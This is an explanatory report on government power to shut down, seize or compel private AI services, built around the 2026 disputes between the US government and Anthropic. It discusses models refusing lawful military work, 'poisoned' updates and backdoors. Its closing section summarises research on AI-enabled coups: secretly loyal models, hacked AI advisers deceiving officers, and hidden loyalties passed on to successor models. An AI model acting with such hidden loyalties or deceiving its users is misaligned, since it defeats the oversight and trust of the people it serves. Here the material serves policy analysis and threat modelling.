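Lutnick needed Anthropic's staff to switch the models off, since he had no access to the company's servers and sent nobody to seize them. The staff did so the same Friday night, although Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding. Penalties were one reason to comply. Bove gives others, including that open conflict with the administration could have disrupted Anthropic's federal contracts and its plans to sell shares to the public.

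Anthropic also accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Nobody doubted that Lutnick was the Commerce Secretary or that his administration had lawfully taken office. In a struggle over who governs, a company might be unsure who holds an office and whether the administration is lawful. Its lawyers would probably ask more questions, and its engineers might be less willing to carry out the order.

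Still, a faction that controlled the Commerce Department could send the same kind of letter without giving reasons, publishing the text or getting another department's approval. Publicity was the main restraint in June. Anthropic announced the order within hours, and members of Congress, security experts and a customer had challenged it within eleven days.

Because the government could keep the models off, it also had influence over the terms of their return. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and said that it blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The models came back slightly more restrictive, because the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

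Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to work alongside the official testers. It also offered computing power for government research and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of this continued existing work. An executive order of 2 June had set up a scheme for testing models before release. Participation was voluntary under the order, but less clearly so after Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part.

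The first return was also conditional. In the letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to change the restrictions if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to its other partners, including foreign ones.

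### Cutting off a named person

The US government can also use sanctions, most of which rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to cut people off from American services. A provider has to find the accounts belonging to anyone named on a sanctions list, but does not have to work out anyone's nationality. A sanctions order overrides any contract that promises to keep the service running.

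Even so, a sanction can threaten far more people than it names. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Khan, who reportedly lost his Microsoft email as a result, was one user of the court's email service. Before Microsoft corrected its testimony to the British Parliament, it was reported to have threatened to withdraw the whole service. If it did, the sanctions against one man put everyone's email at risk. In both cases, the company's reading of its legal risk strongly influenced how many people were affected.

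Sanctions law does not require showing that technology has crossed a border, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But the act that authorizes these sanctions also bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Harvard Law Review therefore considers sanctions law an even weaker basis than export law for a general ban on a model. Sanctions are better suited to cutting off a particular customer.

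The US government has sometimes given affected customers time to adjust. When it banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, it let American users keep receiving updates for a while. It also issued licences that kept existing Huawei networks running. Chavez points out that officials did this at their own discretion, without any clear rule. Anthropic's customers had no such period. Legion told the court that it lost Fable 5, the newest tool its developers were using, "instantaneously".

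## Government takeover and compelled use of private services

The June 2026 order switched off two of Anthropic's models, but it gave the government no right to run them, or to make Anthropic run them on terms the company had refused. Those powers need a separate legal basis. The United States has used them before, most fully in the First World War, when it controlled the country's radio stations, telephones and telegraphs.

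### Radio, telephones and telegraphs in the First World War

The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close private radio stations in wartime or hand them to a government department, with compensation for their owners. On 6 April 1917, the day the United States declared war on Germany, President Woodrow Wilson ordered the Navy to take over the stations it needed and close the rest. The commercial stations mostly exchanged telegraph messages with ships or across oceans, since regular public broadcasting had not begun. Amateurs had to shut down. The Navy already had its own stations and trained operators, so it could run the stations it took over. It later asked Congress to make its control permanent. Congress refused, and the commercial stations returned to private hands on 1 March 1920, more than fifteen months after the fighting stopped.

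On 16 July 1918 Congress passed a joint resolution that let the president take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system if he thought national security required it. Six days later Wilson took over every telephone and telegraph company and put the Post Office in charge, although it had no experience comparable to running a national telephone network. Nobody had to occupy an exchange, because his proclamation, quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), made the change take effect at midnight on 31 July "without further act or notice".

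The proclamation put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge but let him work through the existing owners and managers, and he mostly did. The companies signed contracts that gave the government their revenue in return for fixed payments. Although this was legally a takeover, the same people kept running the same equipment. Burleson could still replace anyone who resisted. In March 1919 he removed Clarence Mackay, the head of Postal Telegraph, and installed a telephone executive.

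Customers kept their telephones but often paid more. Burleson introduced a charge for new connections and then a national schedule of rates, which took effect in January 1919. South Dakota sued because the new rates were higher than those the state allowed. The companies replied that they were now working for the United States and had no stake in the dispute. Opponents also pointed out that the war had effectively ended in November, before Burleson issued the rates.

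The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against South Dakota on 2 June 1919, with one dissent. Chief Justice Edward White wrote that judges could not consider whether conditions had justified the takeover, or whether the president's motives were proper, because Congress had left that decision to him. The ruling would have equally protected a president with worse motives than Wilson's. The resolution itself contained a better safeguard, since it ended federal control once the president proclaimed peace. Before any such proclamation, Congress voted in July 1919 to return the companies to their owners, and government control ended that month, a year after it began.

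### A seizure without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills hours before a planned strike. No statute clearly allowed it, and he relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. His Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the seizure was unlawful because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave the president the power to order it.

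Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and courts now rely on his separate opinion more than on the majority's. He judged a president's power by what Congress had done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An example involving an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest | Congress passes a resolution like that of 1918 for AI services |
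| Neither authorised nor ruled it out | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" | No law deals with the seizure, and the president cites an emergency |
| Expressed or implied its opposition | At its "lowest ebb" | Congress has rejected a seizure power or prescribed a different procedure |

If a president sent officials to run an AI company and cited only his duty to protect the country, his lawyers would first look for a statute. A 1948 provision still allows the president to seize a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it covers "articles or materials", which describes shells or servers better than an online service. Without a statute, the lawyers would argue that Congress has neither authorized nor prohibited the seizure of AI companies, and that the emergency justifies acting in this "zone of twilight".

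The company would reply that Congress has already addressed seizure. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. On this view, Congress chose to let presidents place compulsory orders but not take over the business. The company has the better argument, particularly if the dispute is about contract terms. However, letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding its use, and judges might be more sympathetic to a president responding to an attack on the country.

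Winning in court also takes time. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted 55 days, although a district judge ruled against it after three weeks. A faction might need an AI service for only a few days.

### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code as *War powers of President*, is the closest existing statute to the wartime powers of 1917 and 1918. Congress added the power over wire facilities in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and amended the section again in 1947 and 1951.

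| Clause | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Priority messages | During a war involving the United States | Lets the president order carriers to send essential messages first |
| (b) Obstruction | During a war, for the offence | Makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force or threats, and lets the president use troops to prevent obstruction |
| (c) Radio | After the president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, or to preserve neutrality | Lets the president suspend rules, close stations or have a department use them |
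| (d) Wire | After the president proclaims a state or threat of war | Gives similar powers over wire facilities |
| (e) Compensation | When the government uses or controls a facility | Sets out how owners get paid |
| (f) State laws | When the president uses (c) or (d) | Preserves state taxes and police regulations, with exceptions |
| (g) Limits | When the president uses (c) or (d) | Bars rule changes that the communications regulator could not make itself, and wire measures that outlast the deadline |
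| (h) Penalties | When someone wilfully disobeys | Provides for fines and prison |

Clause (a) would do little to give a president priority on an AI service. It applies to carriers, such as telephone companies, so it could get the president's message across the network faster but not move it up the queue for a model.

Clause (c) has the broadest trigger, because presidents often declare national emergencies over matters far less serious than war. It covers mobile masts and satellite ground stations, so a president could use it to stop many people from reaching an AI service on their phones. The service would keep running, and anyone with a cable connection could still use it.

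Clause (d) requires at least a threat of war. Its powers expire no later than six months after the war or threat ends. Congress may end them earlier by a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign, but this limit may no longer be valid. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a similar provision because it let Congress undo an executive decision without sending the president a bill he could veto.

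Under clause (e), the president decides how much the owner should receive. An owner who thinks the amount is too low gets 75% of it and can sue for more. If the president offered $1 billion for the use of a data centre, the owner could take $750 million and ask a court for the rest of what it believes it is owed. The clause covers use and control but does not mention closure, so the owner of a closed facility might have to base its claim on the Constitution.

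The exceptions in clause (f) repeat wording from the 1918 resolution. The Supreme Court had read that wording narrowly in the South Dakota case, so a state probably could not use its own price rules to obstruct a federal takeover.

### Whether a data centre counts as a wire facility

The powers in clause (d) apply to "any facility or station for wire communication". The Communications Act defines wire communication as sending writing, signals, pictures or sounds by wire or cable, including the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". No court appears to have decided whether the powers cover an AI data centre.

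The government could argue that a user's question reaches the data centre by cable and the answer leaves the same way. The data centre also contains routers and gateways that receive and forward messages, activities the definition mentions. Courts have treated internet access as wire communication even when the law did not class its providers as telephone companies. Congress wrote "any facility", and judges have tended to read such words broadly in wartime, as they did in 1919.

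The company could answer that people use an AI service for the model's calculations, not for the delivery of messages. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the communications regulator's general authority did not cover what a television receiver does with a programme after it arrives. A model's calculations similarly happen after the user's message arrives and before the reply is sent. Clause (d) also refers to suspending the regulator's rules for wire facilities, and the regulator has no such rules for inference servers. If a cable connection were enough to qualify, the president could take control of every bank, hospital and home computer in the country.

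The company's reading of clause (d) is more convincing for the servers that run the model, but the government's is more convincing for the network equipment in the same building. The clause is therefore more useful for a shutdown than for a takeover, because closing the network equipment would cut users off, but using the model would require control of the servers.

### What the Defense Production Act can require

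The Defense Production Act lets the government compel the use of a private service while leaving its operator in place. Its main powers of compulsion are in Title I, which lets the president put government orders ahead of others, make a company accept a contract, and allocate goods and services. Congress last extended the Act through September 2026, so any order after that depends on renewal.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that whether the government can use the Act to compel Anthropic depends on what it asks for.

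| Demand | The government's argument | The company's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Process the government's requests first | The law clearly allows this, and agencies do it regularly | There is little to dispute |
| Supply the same model without contractual limits on its use | The weights stay the same, and the president may set conditions when he allocates a service | The limits are part of the product, and the company sells it to nobody without them |
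| Retrain the model to remove its safeguards | The Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology | A retrained model is a new product, which the Act does not clearly cover |

Some federal agencies believe they can require companies to accept orders for things the companies do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant this power. The Act's regulations partly support him. A company may ordinarily reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its usual terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

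Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government if it only wants different contract terms. He considers forced retraining much harder to defend. It might also violate the First Amendment's protection of speech if a court decided that a developer's training choices are expression. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but the government relied on a weaker statute in that case.

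Because disobeying an order can be a crime, a company that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it within days. The government may not have to issue an order. Baker observes that the possibility of one can be enough to produce an agreement.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

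On 24 February 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first treated Claude as a danger to the armed forces and the second treated it as essential to them.

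Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for departments such as Defense to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, but the announcements were still partly coercive. He said that Anthropic "will continue" to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, so it is unknown what would have happened if Anthropic had withdrawn at once. The armed forces meanwhile kept using Claude in the bombing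 campaign against Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

### The government's case and the company's

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law, not a supplier's terms of service, should determine what the armed forces do. A commander cannot plan an operation around a model that may refuse part of it. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping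 control over lawful military uses.

The government also argues that it cannot tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid certain tasks, so it could train a future version to refuse work that the department considered lawful and necessary. The department called this the risk of a "poisoned" update. It might not discover the change until someone needed the model, and by then it could be too late to switch.

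Anthropic replies that it never had the control the Pentagon described. Once it hands over a finished model, other organisations run it, and Anthropic cannot see the department's requests, change the model or shut it down. The two restrictions were contractual promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The cloud companies and the department also test each new version before anyone uses it. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

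Anthropic also argues that the government's own behaviour shows officials did not truly fear sabotage. The department had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". Other agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model. The company argues that the designation punished it for criticising government policy in public.

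Each side has a strong point. A developer can change how its next model behaves, and tests may miss the change. But the same risk exists with every company that sells a closed model, and it does not explain why Hegseth also told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

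| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Section 4713 of Title 41, on federal procurement |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation | 8 April: left the designation in force |
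| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: 2–1 for the Pentagon |

In the judgment of 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the company did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott it. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. Michael told the court on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his next statement, a week later, did not repeat the claim. Lin said the department could still choose another supplier.

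Anthropic, citing *Youngstown*, lost its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin ruled that the company had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority, and that alleging a breach of a statute does not by itself raise a constitutional claim. *Youngstown* is therefore less useful to a company when a president tells his own agencies what to buy than when he seizes the company's property.

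In the Washington court, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those refusals.

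The rulings are partly compatible because section 3252 concerns adversaries, while section 4713 covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The Washington majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but it rejected the retaliation argument she had accepted. In 1919 the Supreme Court refused to look into the president's motives. Lin considered motive because punishing someone for criticising the government can violate the First Amendment even when the official is using a power granted by Congress.

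For now, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain.

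Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

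That day, Michael repeated the Pentagon's position in a television interview, which Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces. He said Anthropic's terms prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are broader than the two restrictions the San Francisco court described, so either the terms had changed or he was describing them loosely.

### What a legal order would not supply

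The government could stop using Claude much faster than it could replace it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's announcement. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, from 5 March to 1 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the move was still unfinished. Lin's injunction may have slowed it, but the department also had advantages that a faction might lack, including money, time and rival suppliers that wanted the work.

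A government that seized only a copy of a model would still need researchers to produce the next one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a replacement model. If downloadable models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, the seized copy would soon lose much of its value.

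Burleson's experience with the telephones shows how much a government can depend on staff. In April 1919 about 8,000 telephone operators in New England went on strike over pay. The federal government had legal control of the network, but service largely stopped across much of the region for several days. Burleson had to agree to a settlement that raised the operators' wages.

AI engineers are harder to replace than telephone operators were, and an order to a company does not stop its employees from resigning. A government could try to recruit from competitors, as Burleson did when he replaced Mackay, but some of those people might refuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity. Their employers may be more willing, since by February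 other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Employees who stay can also work slowly, keep quiet about faults or withhold information their replacements need. An official who does not understand the system would struggle to tell this from an ordinary technical problem. Michael's memorandum warned that a model from a hostile company could contain hidden biases or backdoors. If Hegseth had forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, the Pentagon would have had to trust the same company's engineers to do it.

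## Government communications and the authority to give orders

An official who wants to stop or redirect a private AI service has to get an order to the company that runs it. A government with its own AI service can bypass the company if government administrators hold the credentials. The channels that carry orders and the AI services inside government are therefore separate control points, and a faction might hold one without the other.

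### Channels for orders and alerts

The American government used letters, meetings and email in its disputes with Anthropic. A faction would struggle to monopolise such ordinary channels, but an impostor could use them to impersonate the government.

Governments also have more specialised ways to reach the public, such as emergency alerts. FEMA, the American emergency management agency, cites section 706 of the Communications Act as the source of the rules on how broadcasters and mobile companies deliver official alerts. If an alert sounded on every phone in a city, each officer would know that his colleagues had heard it too, whereas a chatbot's private answers cannot give him that knowledge. The alert would not, however, give the sender any control over an AI model.

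Controlling the channels would also let a faction block other messages. A company that doubts an order will want to ask another official about it. If the faction had cut the telephones, as Jaruzelski did in Poland, the company might see only one order and not know that anyone disputed it.

### AI services inside government

GenAI.mil is the US military's general-purpose AI platform. The War Department launched it on 9 December 2025 for civilian employees, contractors and troops, with Google's Gemini as the only model (War Department, 2025). The department added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). It had also planned to include Claude until its dispute with Anthropic.

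DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.2 million users of the platform in April. About ten weeks later, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put the number at 1.7 million, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) gives 3 million users, but that is about how many people are eligible to use the platform. The two lower figures probably count everyone who has ever tried it, so they are a poor measure of how many people depend on it.

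Much of the work the military does with its version of ChatGPT is clerical. The tool helps with documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can set it up for repeated jobs such as filling out travel forms. Stanley said the platform supported more than 100,000 custom agents. Losing it would slow many offices, but there is no public evidence that it would stop the armed forces from fighting.

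The platform's three models are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. Edwards writes that GenAI.mil already hosts products from seven companies at levels 6 and 7, which are for classified data. Edwards probably confused GenAI.mil with separate classified networks, since Stanley said in the same speech that the department was still considering moving GenAI.mil to higher classification levels.

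The department has only partly disclosed who controls the platform. Emil Michael heads its research and engineering office, where a team built GenAI.mil. Stanley's office, the CDAO (2026), belongs to the same part of the department and has been moving other software onto the platform. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, therefore also oversees both the team that built GenAI.mil and the CDAO. The department's announcements do not identify who holds the administrator credentials, or how many people must agree before someone changes a model's instructions or cuts off a unit's access.

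Civilian agencies and Congress rely more on commercial products. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that the government's central purchasing agency signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and that congressional offices largely use the same versions as the public. Someone who altered one of those models could influence Congress and the agencies it oversees at the same time.

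### Why a genuine order may lack authority

A company that receives an order can check that it came from the official named on it and that nobody has changed it. The company can telephone the official's office on a known number, but a digital signature is a stronger check. The official's computer uses a secret key to produce a signature from the order's text, and the company checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the text since it was signed.

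A valid digital signature on an order proves only that someone with the official's key signed it. It does not prove that the official had the power to give the order or still holds the job. Someone has to cancel a dismissed minister's key, and in a disputed transfer of power both sides may claim control of the office that cancels keys.

Lawyers need to check who holds the office, whether a law gives that office this power over this kind of service, and whether the official followed the required procedure. A genuine order can still be unlawful. President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do it.

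Hegseth's instruction to military contractors to end all business with Anthropic was just as genuine, but a judge later found he had no authority to give it. A contractor who read his announcement that day could not reliably tell which parts a court would uphold.

### The dispute over access to federal systems

The conflict over the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) shows how control of a government system can change hands without force. President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025 to make government technology more efficient, and Elon Musk led it until May.

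DOGE's staff soon asked the Social Security Administration for access to systems that held personal details of millions of Americans. According to a court opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration* (2026), a standoff followed, career officials resigned, and a new acting head gave DOGE the access.

Unions and a retirees' group sued in February 2025. According to Law&Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*, Judge Ellen Hollander in Maryland ordered DOGE to stay out of the systems, delete the personal data it held and remove any software it had installed. She later allowed limited access to anonymised records. In June the Supreme Court suspended her restrictions while the case continued. TRT World's *US Supreme Court allows DOGE to access broad Social Security data* reports that the order was unsigned and gave no reasons, and that three justices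 dissented.

Courts have since reached different results about different agencies, including the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal employees' records.

| Systems | Ruling | Was the access lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Social Security | April 2026: the full Fourth Circuit appeals court lifts Hollander's injunction | Not decided |
| Education Department, Treasury and OPM | Three Fourth Circuit judges refuse, 2–1, to block access during the case | Not decided, but the majority expected the unions to lose |
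| OPM, in a New York case | October 2026: a federal court rules against OPM | No |

The government argues that a team ordered to find waste in a payment system needs to be able to see it, but it has won in court mostly on procedural grounds. TRT World's *US court allows Trump's DOGE to access sensitive data* reports that, in the case about three agencies, the majority held that the unions had not shown how the access would injure them. The majority added that giving access was probably not a "final agency action", the kind of decision that people can challenge in court.

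The New York court ruled that OPM broke the Privacy Act by disclosing the records of tens of millions of current, former and prospective federal workers to DOGE, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026). DOGE had existed for 21 months by the time of the ruling. The court will choose a remedy later, Trujillo (2026) reports in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*. The plaintiffs want DOGE's people to delete any copies they still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

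In the Social Security case, the courts first ruled on facts that turned out to be wrong. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* reports that the government filed corrections in January 2026 disclosing unauthorised data sharing, use of an unapproved server and the possible exposure of about 1,000 people's data. Judge Toby Heytens, who wrote the majority opinion in April, called the admissions "alarming". Judge Robert King wrote in dissent that officials had given Hollander "patently false information". Hollander has since opened an inquiry into whether DOGE disobeyed her orders, and she refused a government request to cancel it, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

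Heytens also had to decide whether the plaintiffs had suffered the kind of injury that allowed them to sue. He compared their complaint with the long-established civil wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs, which includes using a forged court order to inspect their papers. By that comparison, real officials who give people access they have no legal right to can do the same kind of harm as a forger.

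DOGE's dispute was about reading records, and nobody questioned that Trump was president. DOGE's method of gaining access would still work for an AI service that an agency runs itself. A new agency head could tell staff to create administrator accounts for his allies, and only one employee would have to agree. That is also why the resignations at Social Security did not prevent DOGE's access. Resignations would be a greater obstacle to someone who wanted to keep an AI service running, because that takes skilled people every day.

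### Two orders for one service

Suppose two people have each taken the oath as president after a disputed election. A company runs an AI service that the public, the ministries and the army all use. At 9 a.m. the incumbent's interior minister orders the company to suspend the service because it is spreading false results. At 9:40 the challenger's defence minister orders it to reserve the service for the army. Both signatures are valid, and both ministers confirm their orders by telephone.

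Both orders would cut off the public, so they conflict only over the army. A company looking for a compromise might cut off the public first and argue about the army later, but that would be a mistake if neither minister had the power to order the public cutoff.

Obeying whichever order arrives first is quick and requires no political judgement, but it favours plotters, who can have a letter ready before the crisis starts, over a lawful government, which has to react. The developer's cloud provider may also have received the same two orders in the opposite sequence. The developer would then suspend its own service while the cloud provider gave the army exclusive use of the copies it resells.

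In ordinary times companies obey the recognised office-holder, as Anthropic did in June 2026. That rule doesn't work here because the two sides disagree about who holds the office. The courts, the election authority and foreign governments may each give the company a different answer. The rule also favours an incumbent who refuses to leave, since the company already has his ministers' contact details. Even an undisputed office-holder may exceed his powers, as Hegseth did with the contractors.

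If the company preserves the existing service, the public, the ministries and the army keep the access they had the day before, and nobody gains more. The company can easily reverse this decision, and neither side gets what it asked for. But preserving the service may still favour one side, such as officers already using it to plan a coup. It would also be the wrong choice if the service really were dangerous, for example because its agents were breaking into other companies' systems.

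In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, pointed out another danger of doing nothing. He argued that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough for a coup. Likewise, if a dozen companies all stayed neutral, they could let one that had joined the coup act unopposed.

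Waiting for a court leaves the decision to people with the authority to make it, but the company still has to decide what to do with the service in the meantime. Judges can issue a temporary order within days, but a final ruling takes far longer. In the Social Security case, the plaintiffs waited 14 months just for permission to demand evidence. Judges also depend on what officials tell them, and a faction has a strong incentive to lie to them, while each side might even have its own court.

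Davidson suggests that an AI system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. A company's lawyers could make the same prediction on the first morning of an emergency. The good-faith condition is needed because the court might have joined a coup, but Filan objects that good faith is hard to define. Two honest lawyers could also make different predictions.

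For the first few hours, preserving the service is probably the least harmful of the four rules, if the company asks a court for an urgent ruling and makes an exception for dangers it can verify itself. The exception needs a high standard of proof because the interior minister has already claimed that the service is harmful. These measures don't help if soldiers are there to force the administrators to comply.

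### Whether AI could replace the people a coup needs

In this case, people at the company decide whether to obey. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove many such people from the process. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. They assume that AI will surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which they consider plausible within five or ten years, though they acknowledge that the systems of 2025 are far from this.

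| Risk | How it reduces the need for cooperation | Main safeguards they propose |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | They replace soldiers and officials who might refuse | Train systems to follow the law, and divide control of military AI among several people |
| AI systems with a hidden loyalty | They appear to serve an institution until one person needs them | Audit models and training data, restrict even senior executives' access, and buy from several suppliers |
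| Exclusive access to the best AI | A few people gain abilities that once required large staffs | Share capabilities with other institutions, and disclose how companies use their computing power |

The risks can reinforce one another. A chief executive might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then have them build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually to systems the army buys. Only the first two risks require governments or armies to have deployed AI widely. A small group with exclusive access to AI could use it to hack existing weapons or secretly build new ones.

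In one of the paper's scenarios, which is close to Singh's account of coups, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has already succeeded. GenAI.mil has enough users for this, but it doesn't yet seem to be that kind of adviser, since its published uses are mostly office work. Its users can also now compare three companies' models.

Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, which he called "very made up". He thought some of the necessary steps were likely, but thought it less likely that a leader would attempt something so extreme or that the technology would work. If each of those two steps has a 40% chance, the chance of both is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a company's leaders and a head of state could each attempt a coup. The calculation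 mainly helps show which steps his estimate depends on.

He also acknowledged a technical problem with his own argument, that building a hidden loyalty into all of an army's systems could be too difficult. There would be hundreds of specialised systems for drones, vehicles and communications, and human contractors or other AI models might review their designs.

Filan objected to the safeguard of training AI to follow the law, because a military of perfectly law-abiding machines might prevent a justified rebellion. The United States exists because some British subjects broke the law. The law can also be unclear, as in the case of the two ministers. Davidson agreed that strict obedience to the law might make existing arrangements too hard to change. He added that the choice is unavoidable, because anyone who automates an army also decides, perhaps without noticing, whom it will support in a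 constitutional crisis.

A leader with enough power could remove the safeguards, though Forethought argues that removing some of them requires another party's consent. Its example is that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own. But a government can switch to companies that accept its terms, as the Pentagon did after its break with Anthropic. A contractual limit is therefore weak unless most of the capable suppliers insist on it.

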